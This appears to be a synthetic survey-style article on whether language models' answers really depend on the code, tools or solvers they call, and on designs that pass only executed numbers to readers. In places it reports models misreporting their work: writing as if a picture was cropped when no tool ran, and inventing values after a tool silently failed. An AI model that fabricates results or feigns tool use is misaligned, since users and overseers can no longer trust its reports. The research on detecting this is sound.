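Among Qwen models of 8B and up, the larger ones matched their own traces more often and followed edited traces less often. Somov and colleagues think the stronger models compute the answer directly from the function. Results on their other tasks fit this explanation. Models judged 82 percent of the fact-checking claims correctly without a checklist, and they often kept their verdict when the checklist changed. In a chemistry grading task, models were right only 27 percent of the time without a rubric, and the strongest models followed the edits much better.

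A model that answers 7 is right about the function, and the standard prompt didn't warn it that someone might have edited the trace. But a warning made little difference. Somov and colleagues told Qwen-3 8B to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", and its score on the stricter measure stayed at 30 percent for code, rose from 52 to 63 percent for chemistry and fell from 31 to 21 percent for fact-checking. Training it on pairs of responses, with the one that followed the edit marked as better, raised the chemistry score to 73 percent and the code score to 37 percent but didn't improve the fact-checking score.

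The models also followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. This makes correcting a model's working a less promising way to correct its answer. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases, since corrections are only possible where the model has already made a mistake, and those cases are probably harder.

Somov and colleagues then gave the final step to a tool. The model passed its checklist or trace to the tool, which applied the rule, and the result counted as the decision. The gap between the two measures fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. It stayed large on chemistry for two small models, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which had trouble writing a correct tool call.

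The tool does the calculation for the model and also cuts off the direct path, because the model only has to copy the structure into the call. The experiment can't separate these effects. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the overall improvement to the easier calculation, but they conclude that on the code task the models had been bypassing the trace. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the gaps without a tool are larger in this comparison than in the main results (63 points against 41 for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking).

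### Replacing what a tool returns

Wang and colleagues made the fullest attempt to separate the paths, using models that crop and enlarge parts of a picture. They intervened on six such models at three levels, the coarsest of which was switching the tool off. On V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large pictures, Mini-o3 scored 87.8 percent with cropping and 82.3 percent without it.

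Next, they replaced every crop with a random one from the same picture. Accuracy dropped to 23.6 percent for Mini-o3 and from 91.1 to 30.4 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, while DeepEyes barely changed, at 83.8 percent against 83.3. Missing information alone can't explain Mini-o3's drop, since it got 82.3 percent with no crops at all. It often noticed that the crops were wrong and kept asking for new ones, and in 84.8 percent of runs it reached the limit on calls. Even when they made it answer at that point, its accuracy stayed well below normal. The crops clearly influenced Mini-o3, but this doesn't mean that it needed them.

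Thyme's accuracy barely moved in this test, possibly because Wang and colleagues had few crops to replace. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, read Thyme's runs on similar questions and found that fewer than 10 percent of them called the tool. Often the model just wrote as if it had cropped the picture.

At the finest level, Wang and colleagues kept everything before a single call fixed and compared the real crop with a random one. Before and after the crop, they read off the probability the model would give each option if it had to answer immediately, and calculated

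g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option).

The contribution of the picture itself is g after the real crop minus g after the random crop. They also noted whether g was above 0.95 before the call, in which case the model was already practically sure of the right answer.

| Model | Rise in g after the real crop | Rise in g after a random crop | Calls made when already sure | Contribution of the picture in the other calls |
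|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 37% | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 21% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 64% | 0.55 |

A random crop made DeepEyes almost as confident as the real one did, so most of the effect came from making the call. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, was already confident before nearly two thirds of its calls. The crop added nothing in those cases, but it mattered a great deal when the model was unsure. A test that only counted unchanged answers could not distinguish a model that was already confident from one that made little use of the crop.

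The written reasoning is a weaker guide to whether the answer depends on the code. Wang and colleagues grouped together runs in which the model was already sure and runs in which no crop contributed anything. The reasoning before the tool call already contained the final answer in about 58 percent of these runs, compared with about 28 percent of runs that used the tool well. An answer that appears before the code is a warning sign, but the output may still affect the model's confidence in it.

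The same measurement would work for programs. An experimenter could measure the model's probability for 74 just before and after the output arrives. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which the makers of many commercial models don't provide.

Hou and colleagues trained CodeV, a model that writes Python to work on images, by rewarding each output that a judge found relevant to the question. They then masked the returned images, replaced them with noise or a random crop, or removed them, and counted what changed. The ranges cover all four alterations.

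| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1% | 24.1–50.8% | 8.0–9.6% |
| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3% | 0–0.5% | 4.7–5.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 16.8–39.7% | 2.6–18.3% | 1.0–4.2% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools, even though about nine in ten of its answers stayed the same. When an image was useless, CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or answered directly, and reached the same answer. The reasoning column supports their conclusion, since most of CodeV's reasoning changed and almost none of DeepEyes's did. The answer column is much weaker evidence. The percentages mostly move in steps of about half a point, which implies around 190 questions, so the difference between 5 and 9 percent is about eight answers.

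In mathematics, *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave false tool results to two of Anthropic's Claude models. With unaltered results, Haiku solved all 28 graded problems and Sonnet all 31. With false ones, Haiku solved 21 of 29 and Sonnet 22 of 27. In 213 of the 221 altered runs, the false result came at the first call, when the model had the least chance to have settled on an answer. The eight runs with a later false result all ended with the correct answer. That fits the idea that tool outputs matter less once the model has an answer, but the eight runs came from only two problems.

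An answer can also come from neither the code nor a conclusion reached before it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for values held in internal systems, using a tool that returned nothing usable. When the tool signalled an error, the models never gave a dishonest answer. When it reported "ok" but the value was missing or damaged, 45.3 percent of answers were dishonest. So if a model still gives an answer when the program's output is lost, it may have invented that answer.

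### Taking the interpreter away

On some problems, a model has almost no chance of finding the answer without running code, so researchers can show that the answer depends on the code's output without tampering with that output. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built such problems in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. A hidden formula has many terms, each with its own switch and three of twelve data bits. A term counts as 1 when its switch is on and all three of its bits are 1. A data row's label is 1 if an odd number of terms count as 1.

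The model receives the terms found so far and 32 labelled rows, and has to name the three data bits in the next term. It can work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that from the label. The remainder shows whether the next term was 1 in that row. If it was, all three of its bits must be 1 there, so the model only needs to find the bits that are 1 in every such row. A short program can do this easily, but a model working in prose has to do a very long calculation without a mistake.

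With 255 known terms and no tools, Sol 5.6 answered 1 of 100 problems correctly and Opus 4.8 answered none. A random guess is right once in 220 tries on average. With code execution, Sol 5.6 correctly answered 44 of the 46 problems it completed, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered 49 of 50.

This leaves open whether the models benefited from running the code or from writing it, which might have helped them organise the problem. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each model first solved a step with the interpreter. The researchers then left the successful program and its output in the conversation, told the model that no more code would run, and gave it new rows for the next term. The model could answer and then revise its answer up to three times. Over 500 trials per attempt, the 30B model's accuracy stayed at 0.4 percent, and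 the 4B model's fell from 0.2 percent to zero.

A working program and several chances to reconsider therefore didn't help the model without execution. Earlier ablations by Gao's and Lyu's groups, which removed the solver, support the same conclusion, but here the model also had a program that it knew worked. When a model answers such a question correctly with the interpreter, it almost certainly got the answer from the program's output.

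The conclusion depends on the model as well as the question. With only 15 known terms, Sol 5.6 solved all ten problems without tools and Opus 4.8 solved six. For problems of that size, a correct answer after a program run is much weaker evidence that the program produced it.

### Code that calculates and code that checks

Researchers can also sort programs by what they contribute, without any intervention. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) did this for the OpenMathReasoning project, which produced training data for the winning entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems. They prompted a model to use Python for the difficult calculations and collected 1.2 million solutions. The code was often irrelevant, or only verified calculations that the model had already done in prose.

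They had a second model label each block of code by whether it produced a new result or verified earlier steps, and by whether its contribution was significant, moderate or trivial. A trivial block is one that a few lines of prose could replace. They kept a solution if at least one block was both new and significant, or if more than half of its blocks were new and moderate.

About 15,000 solutions, or 1.25 percent, passed the filter. The rest can't all be counted as using code only to verify, because Moshkov and colleagues also removed solutions with a wrong answer, no code or more than two code blocks. Their description of the filter gives no separate count of verifying blocks, so it supports saying that code "often" only verifies, but not giving a percentage.

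In the next round, with a stronger model writing the solutions, they dropped both labels because filtering by them made the trained model worse. Perhaps code that only checks an answer is still useful to learn from, or perhaps the filter removed too many good solutions.

Such a label describes what the code did in one run. A program that confirmed 74 counts as verification, even though the model might have changed its answer if the program had printed 62. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, records the code's role separately from its timing. The code may produce a result for the answer, check a result found another way, or only print values it was given. It may run before or after the model delivers its first substantial piece of work. Recording the two separately is useful because a model can check a calculation long before it commits to a final answer.

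Better models also seem to check their work more. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason well with code verify intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal more often than weaker ones. Training on examples of such behaviour helped two of three models, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 10.7 points in the reinforcement learning stage, but made Qwen3-8B worse. This is some reason to think that verification code can affect the answer, though the training examples also taught other habits.

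### Reading an answer that does not move

When the output changes but the answer doesn't, the model may have ignored the output. It may also have already known the answer and run the program as a check, or read the false output and rejected it. Comparing the result with the model's performance without tools narrows down the explanation.

| Solves the problem without code? | Answer follows the altered output? | Most likely explanation |
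|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The answer came from the output |
| No | No | The model guessed, or trusted faulty working of its own |
| Yes | Yes | The model preferred the output to its own result |
| Yes | No | The model ignored the output, or checked it and rejected it |

A model's answer can depend on the code even when the model could solve the problem without it. In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave the altered value on 59.2 percent of the problems it could solve without a tool, compared with 4.7 percent for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

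Muse's answers belong in the last row of the table, where the rate of dependence doesn't show whether the model ignored the output or rejected it. The model's behavior after reading the output is more informative. Nearly every model in Yang and colleagues' test called the code executor more often when its results were false, which suggests that many of them noticed something. CodeV's changed reasoning is similar evidence. If neither the reasoning nor the later calls change, as with DeepEyes, the output probably had little influence.

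This method is still imperfect because a model that can solve a problem in a separate run hasn't necessarily solved it before the code ran in the run being tested. Wang and colleagues mostly address this by measuring the model's confidence just before the output arrives. Amonkar and colleagues avoid the problem altogether by using placeholders to hide the numbers from the model.

Code written after the answer is useful evidence when its output could have differed from the answer and someone would have acted on the difference. In the bakery example, suppose the model reaches 62 in prose and then writes a program from the original question that prints 74. If the model switches to 74, the check was useful, even though the same check would change nothing on most questions. If the model instead copies its wrong minus sign into the program, the program will also print 62, and the agreement will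 be no evidence that the answer is right.

Figures from two earlier studies give a rough idea of how much such checks achieve. If a model's prose answers to 100 questions were all wrong, then at the rates Amonkar and colleagues found, programs that computed the answers afresh would print a different answer for about 56 of them, and about 32 of those would be right. A model that kept its own result in over half of the conflicts, as in Xu and colleagues' audit, would switch in fewer than 28 of the 56. If it was equally likely to switch whether or not the output was right, it would correct fewer than 16 answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only an illustration.

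A more direct test would be to plant a wrong answer in the model's prose, run a correct program, and count how often the model switches to the program's answer. Somov and colleagues came closest to this when they corrected wrong structures, and models followed those corrections less often than the other edits.

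## Reasoning steps that stay outside the program

A model's stated answer can match the program's output, and change whenever that output changes, even though the model took the decisive step before the program ran. Gao and colleagues include an example in the prompt for their object-counting task. The question lists two potatoes, two onions, a cauliflower, a cabbage, a lettuce, a chair, two tables and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program starts with a comment that it leaves out the chair, tables and fridges. It then creates a dictionary called `vegetables_to_count`, which pairs each vegetable with its quantity, and adds up the quantities to get 7.

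The interpreter only adds five small numbers. Most of the question is deciding which things are vegetables, and the model does that when it writes the dictionary. If the model left out the lettuce, Python would return 6 without an error. PAL still solved 96.7 percent of these questions, compared with 73.0 percent for chain of thought. Most of that gain probably comes from keeping track of the items and adding them up, since the model has to recognise the vegetables with either method.

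The dictionary also contains only the items that the model selected for counting. In this example, a comment lists the exclusions, but the model doesn't have to write one. To find a missing onion, a reader would have to compare the dictionary with the question.

### Facts from memory

The earlier question of whether a pear would sink in water works the same way, but with facts instead of categories. In Lyu and colleagues' prompt example, the reasoning first gives the two densities in prose, about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre for a pear and 1 for water. It then writes each as a Datalog fact, such as `Has_density("pear", 0.6)`, and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser than water. The solver compares 0.6 with 1 and returns no.

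The answer depends entirely on the pear's density, 0.6, which comes from the model's memory. The program doesn't record a source for it. If the figure came from the weight of a cup of sliced pear, it would include the air between the slices and understate the density of a whole pear, but the solver would return the same answer with the same certainty.

A third example asks whether "Sam Darnold passed the puck" is plausible. The program sets `player_sport` to "football" and `playing_sport` to "hockey", then checks whether the two are equal. Python is comparing two words that the model wrote. The program would also return "not plausible" for a true statement if the model had written "football" in one line and "American football" in the other.

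Lyu and colleagues' human ratings suggest that most of the faults are in the recalled facts and the reasoning around them. Among the StrategyQA chains that reached a correct answer, raters marked the natural-language part as wrong in 30.3 percent (about ten chains) and the code as wrong in 3.0 percent (about one). In an example with a wrong answer, the question was whether the largest city in New Mexico is also known as Yootó. The model correctly identified the city as Albuquerque but recorded Yootó as another name for it, when it is a name for Santa Fe, so any solver would draw the wrong conclusion.

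### Lines that the model runs itself

The model can also leave a gap in the program for a judgement and fill it in while the program runs, as in the system Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) built in *Chain of Code*. One of their questions asks how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program stores each item with its quantity and calls a function named `is_fruit` on each item. That function is undefined, so Python raises an error when it reaches the call.

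The software catches the error and gives the model the question, the earlier lines and a record of every variable's value so far. The model writes what the values should be after the line that failed, for example that `object_is_fruit` is now true. The software puts those values into the program, and Python continues with the next line. The final answer is the value of `answer` when the program ends, which is 7.

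That total leaves out the pepper, which a botanist would call a fruit. In Gao and colleagues' format, the pepper would be missing from the dictionary. Here the program contains the pepper, and the record of values would show that the model judged it not to be a fruit, so a reader who disagrees can find that decision.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 23 difficult tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, using an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

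| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Python runs what it can, the model simulates the rest | 84% |
| Chain of thought | 72% |
| The model simulates every line | 63% |
| Python only | 48% |

The Python-only score counts every program that doesn't run as a failure, so it mostly reflects how many tasks contain a step that is hard to code, such as detecting sarcasm. The full system did especially well on algorithmic tasks, but about as well as chain of thought on tasks that were mainly about language. Simulated lines therefore allow code to be used on more questions, but there is little sign that they improve the judgements themselves.

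The design is risky for anyone who relies on the code having run, because the model takes over after any error, not only when a function requires judgement. If the program misspells a variable name or divides by zero, the model may supply a plausible value for a line that should have stopped the run. Li and colleagues' figures use different colours for the lines that Python ran and the lines that the model simulated. A reader of the final answer would also need to know which lines were simulated.

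### A simulated search compared with a real one

Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue that strict code cannot capture questions that call for interpretation, such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", so in *FLARE* they let the model simulate the whole program. The model writes a plan, then a program in Prolog, a language of facts and rules in which an engine searches for a way to satisfy a query and backs up when a path fails. The model then writes out the search it expects the engine to make, and finally the answer. No engine runs before the answer, so there is no program output to compare the answer with.

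The real engine comes in afterwards, as a test. Arakelyan and colleagues ran each program in Prolog and compared the real search with the simulated one, using a score called ROUGE-Lsum. It measures how much of the two texts matches, in order, line by line, and a score of 1 means that they are the same. They also compared the facts and relations in the program with those in the simulated search:

- If the search used something that wasn't in the program, they counted it as a hallucination. They made an exception for results worked out along the way, such as 11 from 5 + 6.
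- If the program contained something that the search never used, they called the reasoning sub-optimal.

On average, 67 percent of the programs ran, so about a third had no real search to compare with the simulated one. Among the programs that ran, models with higher ROUGE-Lsum scores tended to be more accurate. Simulated searches that led to correct answers also shared more relations with their programs than those that led to wrong answers (37.9 percent versus 29.3 percent) and left fewer unused (4.1 percent versus 7.7 percent).

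Arakelyan and colleagues report that running "semantically precise code" gave an accurate answer in only 47 percent of cases on average, so a model that simulated such programs perfectly would often be wrong. The researchers conclude that a model should stick closely to the facts and search strategy in its program but keep some freedom to reason about vaguer concepts.

That may be good advice for accuracy, but it makes the program a weaker explanation of the answer. When a model gets the right answer from a program that would have returned a wrong one, something other than the program produced the answer. The ROUGE-Lsum score can fail to reflect this, because a simulated search could match the real one on nineteen lines out of twenty and differ only on the line that determines the answer. The score may also correlate with accuracy partly because some questions are easier both to simulate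 and to answer.

Another of their experiments suggests that the program matters little for questions of judgement. They had three models answer straight after writing the plan, without a program or a simulated search. Average accuracy on the word problems in GSM8K was 33.8 percent with the plan alone and 64.0 percent with the full method. On StrategyQA it was 67.8 percent with both.

### When a search replaces an argument

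Even in mathematics, where a program can do much more of the work, some reasoning often stays outside it, because many problems require a general claim and a program usually checks particular cases. *From Proof to Program* studies this with 1,679 competition problems. GPT-5 judged whether Python would help with each problem and whether it would be enough by itself, and the researchers kept the problems for which code helps but is not sufficient.

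One problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the product of one pair plus the product of another equals the product of the third. Gemini-2.5-Flash worked through one case by hand and found that 6 to 11 works, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script "to ensure there are no other solutions". The script found two more, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7.

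These are all the solutions, but the script can't show that because it can only try finitely many starting points, while the problem covers infinitely many. A pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1681, or 41 × 41.

A short argument closes the gap. Call the smallest of the six numbers n. The largest product that any pair can have is

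(n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20.

The smallest sum that two pairs can have uses the four smallest numbers:

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2.

A solution must therefore satisfy 2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20. This simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n can be at most 6. The script now has only six starting points to check, and its result completes a proof. The model had already written the boundary case, n² − 3n − 18 = 0, but used it only to find one solution.

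Some claims don't need such an argument. One example can prove that a solution exists, and a program can check every case when there are finitely many. Another solution in the paper concerns the most cells that a king can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating any, if it cannot move vertically. Printing a path of 43 cells would prove that 43 is possible. Showing that no path is longer takes an argument or a search of every path, and the solution included neither.

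The researchers tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a code interpreter. For problems with correct final answers, GPT-5 compared a model's two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. The table shows results for five models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Judge preferred the solution with code |
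|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Average of seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 47.6% |

The 19.3-point gain in final-answer accuracy was o4-mini's. The abstract of *From Proof to Program* also reports that models without tools won up to 41.5 percent more of the comparisons, but that figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which got slightly fewer answers right with code. The two models that gained most from code are also the only two whose solutions with code the judge preferred. But with code, both left out more of the steps in the reference solutions, and a separate model that grades individual steps gave their steps lower marks.

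On average, solutions with code were slightly worse, missing 48.8 percent of the reference steps compared with 46.2 percent without code. The researchers acknowledge that this measure also penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference. The change in the kind of error is clearer. With an interpreter, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions, and the gap generally widened as they ran more code. Harder problems may have contributed to that trend, since they probably lead to both more runs and weaker arguments.

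The researchers also read the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model and found that the models had used the tool in place of reasoning in 38 of the 70 (54.3 percent). That figure is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because they chose the solutions most likely to show it.

Researchers tested two remedies for GPT-4.1's overreliance on code. The first was a prompt instruction to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the model's usual ones in 52.7 percent of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. The second was to train the model on pairs of solutions with the same final answer, one of which relied too heavily on code. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions in 58.2 percent of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6 percent.

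### Judgements a reader can inspect

Some steps, unlike the missing step in the integer problem, have no coded or proved version. Li and colleagues point out that a function for detecting sarcasm would have to handle more special cases than anyone could write down. A system that accepted only fully computed answers would have to refuse questions that need such steps. Defenders of program-aided answers can also reply that a chain of thought contains the same judgements spread through its sentences, while a program can put each one in a named place where a reader can find it.

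A reader who had a list of those values could first sort them by origin. Lyu and colleagues' format already helps, because its comments label each step as resting on the question or on outside knowledge. Software could check that a quoted phrase appears in the question, leaving the reader to check the rest. But the model writes these labels too, and they can be wrong. In the program about Martin's weight, discussed earlier, one line sets the number of weeks to 5, which comes from the question, but its label lists the support as the fact that a week has seven days.

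The reader could then change a value and run the program again to see whether the answer depends on it.

| Value in the program | Origin | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two potatoes | The question | With any other number |
| Lettuce counts as a vegetable | The model's judgement | If it doesn't, the total is 6 |
| A pepper is not a fruit | The model's judgement | If it is, the total is 8 |
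| A pear's density is 0.6 | The model's memory | Above 1, the pear sinks |
| Darnold's sport is football | The model's memory | If it is hockey, the statement is plausible |

From this, the reader can see where to focus. They don't need the exact density of a pear, only whether it is above or below 1, which they could test in a bowl of water. The pepper is a matter of definition, so the reader can choose the meaning they had in mind. In a longer program, software could change each value in turn and list the ones that affect the answer, but it would miss cases where the answer changes only if two values are wrong together.

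The method works best when the judgements are small parts of a larger calculation. Li and colleagues found that code didn't help with Ruin Names, a task that asks whether a change to a name is funny. A program for it would be little more than a call to a function such as `is_funny`, and isolating that judgement would tell the reader nothing new.

A list of values also leaves out judgements that aren't values, such as the sound rule that a pear sinks only if it is denser than water. The bakery program that wrongly subtracts the returned loaves has the same list as the correct one (200, 93, 39 and 6), and every number matches the question. To find the mistake, the reader has to check the formula too.

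## Designs in which only executed results can appear in the answer

Only someone who understands the question can check a program's formula, but software can deliver the program's result to the reader unchanged. Four kinds of design are meant to do this, and they differ in how much of the answer the model may still write.

Suppose a firm's revenue went from $250 million in 2024 to $230 million in 2025, while its costs went from $200 million to $210 million. A user asks how revenue changed in 2025, and the model writes a program that computes two growth rates:

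- `revenue_growth = (230 - 250) / 250 * 100`
- `cost_growth = (210 - 200) / 200 * 100`

Python returns −8.0 for the first and 5.0 for the second, so a correct answer is "Revenue fell 8.0 percent in 2025." A model that writes this sentence itself can get the direction wrong ("Revenue rose 8.0 percent"), use the wrong variable ("Revenue rose 5.0 percent"), attach the wrong unit ("Revenue fell by $8.0 million", when it fell by $20 million) or make up a number ("Revenue fell 9.4 percent"). The program can be wrong too. If it divides by 230 instead of 250, it returns −8.7.

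### Returning the output alone

PAL and Faithful CoT were the first such designs for language models, and here they would return −8.0. The model writes nothing after the program runs, so it can't report the fall as a rise or make up a figure. But the reader has to know that −8.0 is a percentage and that it refers to revenue. If the program's last line returns `cost_growth` by mistake, the reader gets 5.0 and can't notice the error.

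The program can also print a whole sentence and work out the verb along with the number:

- `verb = "fell" if revenue_growth < 0 else "rose"`
- `print(f"Revenue {verb} {abs(revenue_growth):.1f} percent in 2025.")`

The first line chooses the verb from the sign of the growth rate. The second drops the minus sign, rounds to one decimal place and prints "Revenue fell 8.0 percent in 2025." Even this small program mishandles a year with no change, for which it would print "rose 0.0 percent."

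The larger problem is that the software treats anything the program prints as output. The model could have written `print("Revenue rose 8.0 percent in 2025.")`, and the reader would get that sentence with the same guarantee. This is the same problem as `print(74)` in the bakery example, but it is harder to catch automatically, because a program that prints a sentence always contains some typed words.

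### Letting software fill in the numbers

A model can write the sentence and leave the numbers to software. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, gave models a table of named data fields and prompted them to write a field's name in double braces wherever the text needed its value. Ordinary software then replaced each name with the value. For the revenue question, the model would write

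`Revenue fell {{ revenue_growth | abs }} percent in 2025.`

The `abs` removes the minus sign so that the reader doesn't see "fell −8.0 percent". The notation also allows small calculations. In one of the researchers' examples, a model added the scores from two quarters of a basketball game to get the half-time score.

The model can't insert a made-up 9.4 through a reference, because the software fills in only values it has. The method still lets the model type digits directly. A stricter version could reject any draft that contains typed digits, though it would not catch a phrase such as "almost a tenth".

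The model still chooses the verb and the field. It can wrongly write "rose" before the right reference, or refer to `cost_growth` in a sentence about revenue and produce "Revenue rose 5.0 percent." Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 summaries of basketball games and found that 99.8 percent were right with GPT-3.5 and 99.5 percent with GPT-4. A simple program that searched finished text for values from the table and linked each one to a field was right only 35.4 and 46.1 percent of the time, because the same number can appear in several fields.

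References also show the reader where each number came from. The researchers asked 60 people to judge whether summaries of games matched the statistics. In the faulty summaries, they had replaced one reference with a reference to a different field whose value was within two units. People who could hover over a number to see its source were no better at spotting errors, though they decided 20 percent faster, felt 5 percent more confident and found the task 14 percent easier.

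Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, measured how often models reported an increase as a decrease, or the reverse. They had two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, write up 30 significant clinical trial results twice under each of seven methods. A reviewer who didn't know which method had produced a report judged whether it kept the right direction. When the models wrote freely, they reversed the direction in 14 of the 117 reports that stated one clearly (12.0 percent). When they only chose what went into the slots of a fixed template, they reversed it in 17 of 119 (14.3 percent). The difference of three reports is too small to show that templates increase reversals, but there is no sign that having software fill in the values reduces them.

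### Checking the numbers before the reader sees them

Some systems let the model write the numbers too, then compare them with recorded results. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a scheme for chat assistants that answer from official statistics. The data source returns each value with an identifier and a record of what it measures, the country, the year and the unit. The model must put every number it quotes in a tag containing the identifier. When the software displays the answer, it looks up the record and compares the quoted number with the recorded value. A number that matches gets a mark, one that doesn't gets a warning, and one without a tag gets neither. The software adds the mark, so the model can't fake it by typing a tick.

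The designer sets the rule for what counts as a match. It may require exact equality or allow rounding, a change of scale (such as to thousands), or a margin of error for numbers introduced by a word like "about". In Solatorio's example, the recorded growth of the Philippine economy in 2024 is 5.69201612823412 percent, and the model wrote 5.69. The rule required exact equality, so the software put a warning next to a correctly rounded number.

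Minus signs cause a worse problem. An exact comparison flags the correct sentence "Revenue fell 8.0 percent" because the record contains −8.0. If the software ignores the sign, it will also mark "Revenue rose 8.0 percent" as verified. The comparison doesn't cover the surrounding words, so the model could write that revenue rose 5.0 percent and tag the 5.0 with the record for cost growth, and the software would mark it as verified. A reader would find the mistake only by opening the record.

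Fan and colleagues found a real case of this kind. A report on a drug trial described a decrease as an increase, but it used numbers that appeared in the evidence. FActScore, an established automatic measure of factual support, gave the report a perfect score.

Solatorio's scheme covers only values that the source has recorded. If the source holds the two revenues but not the growth rate, −8.0 gets no mark. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also handles calculated values as it analyses a dataset and writes a paper about it. The software labels every number in the program's output, and the model must link each number in the results section to a label. For a new number, the model writes a formula that uses the labelled values, and the software works out the result. A rule-based check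 then tests whether every number links to the right value. A reader can click on the 8.0 and follow it to the formula, the table and the lines of code that produced the table.

The words around a linked number can still misinterpret it. The system wrote ten papers repeating a published study of the treatment of newborns. All ten analyses were correct, but two of the papers misinterpreted the results. Ifargan and colleagues made those papers before they added the links, so this doesn't test the links. But the links would only have shown where the numbers came from, not whether the text interpreted them correctly.

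Several financial assistants from late 2026 block unsupported numbers instead of just marking them. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), code rejects any draft containing a number that isn't in a set of computed notes, and the user gets a plainer text built from the notes. The code doesn't check whether a note is about the company the user asked about, so a rival's growth of −3.0 percent could appear as that company's own. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) compares each number with the run or data field cited as its source, and a matching value from another run doesn't count. It also rejects as evidence any file that the model wrote, so the model can't save 9.4 in a file and then cite the file. It doesn't guarantee that unit labels are right, so "Revenue fell by $8.0 million" might still get through even if the unit is wrong.

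To check what each number in a financial report means, *NumTrace* (2026) compares the company, concept, period, unit and scope that the report gives for it with those at the source. This would catch a report that presents growth in costs as growth in revenue, or a percentage as dollars. But the final scoring needs reference answers, so the method is more useful for testing a system than for checking its answer to a new question.

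Blocking also has side effects, as in SAGE, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAGE's software compares every number in a results table with the values the experiments measured, allowing a difference of 1 percent for rounding. It puts dashes in place of any number it can't match. A reviewing model found blank or degraded tables in all eight papers it read. In one, the text gave a standard deviation of 0.0002 while the matching table cell was blank, because the check covered tables but not prose. A fault in how the software read commas also turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000" and blanked 24 correct values in one paper before Ma and colleagues fixed it.

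The papers could also be wrong about things other than numbers. One paper named the Friedman-1 dataset, but the program had used California housing data. Ma and colleagues found similar mismatches in a rival system's papers and regard them as an open problem. A sentence about method contains no number to look up, so to check it the software would have to work out what the program did and compare that with the sentence.

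### Computing the conclusion

The remaining option is for the software to compute the conclusion and put it in the answer, regardless of what the model wrote. The model can explain the result but can't change it.

Fan and colleagues built a version of this for statistical reports. Before the model writes anything, software lists the claims that the report may contain. Each entry holds the source, the numbers, the direction and how strongly the report may state the claim. The software prints the numbers and directions from the list, and the model writes only the linking text. For the revenue question, the entry would hold −8.0 percent together with "fell". Of the 120 trial reports written this way, 116 kept the right direction, four didn't state a clear one, and none reversed it. This is unsurprising because the software copies the direction from the record, but free writing and templates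 both started from the same record and went wrong in more than one report in ten.

Fixing the list in advance also controls which numbers appear together. In a study of brain scans, 10,041 connections differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight. Only 8 still differed after the analysis adjusted for body mass index, the measure that had defined the two groups. A model could mislead readers by accurately reporting the 10,041 alone. The software put both numbers into a single claim, so the first couldn't appear without the second.

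Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, ask when software can guarantee a conclusion in this way. They split the work of a model and a solver into three steps:

1. Formalising, in which the model turns the question into something a solver can process.
2. Deciding, in which the solver returns a verdict.
3. Narrating, in which the model turns the verdict into the answer that the user reads.

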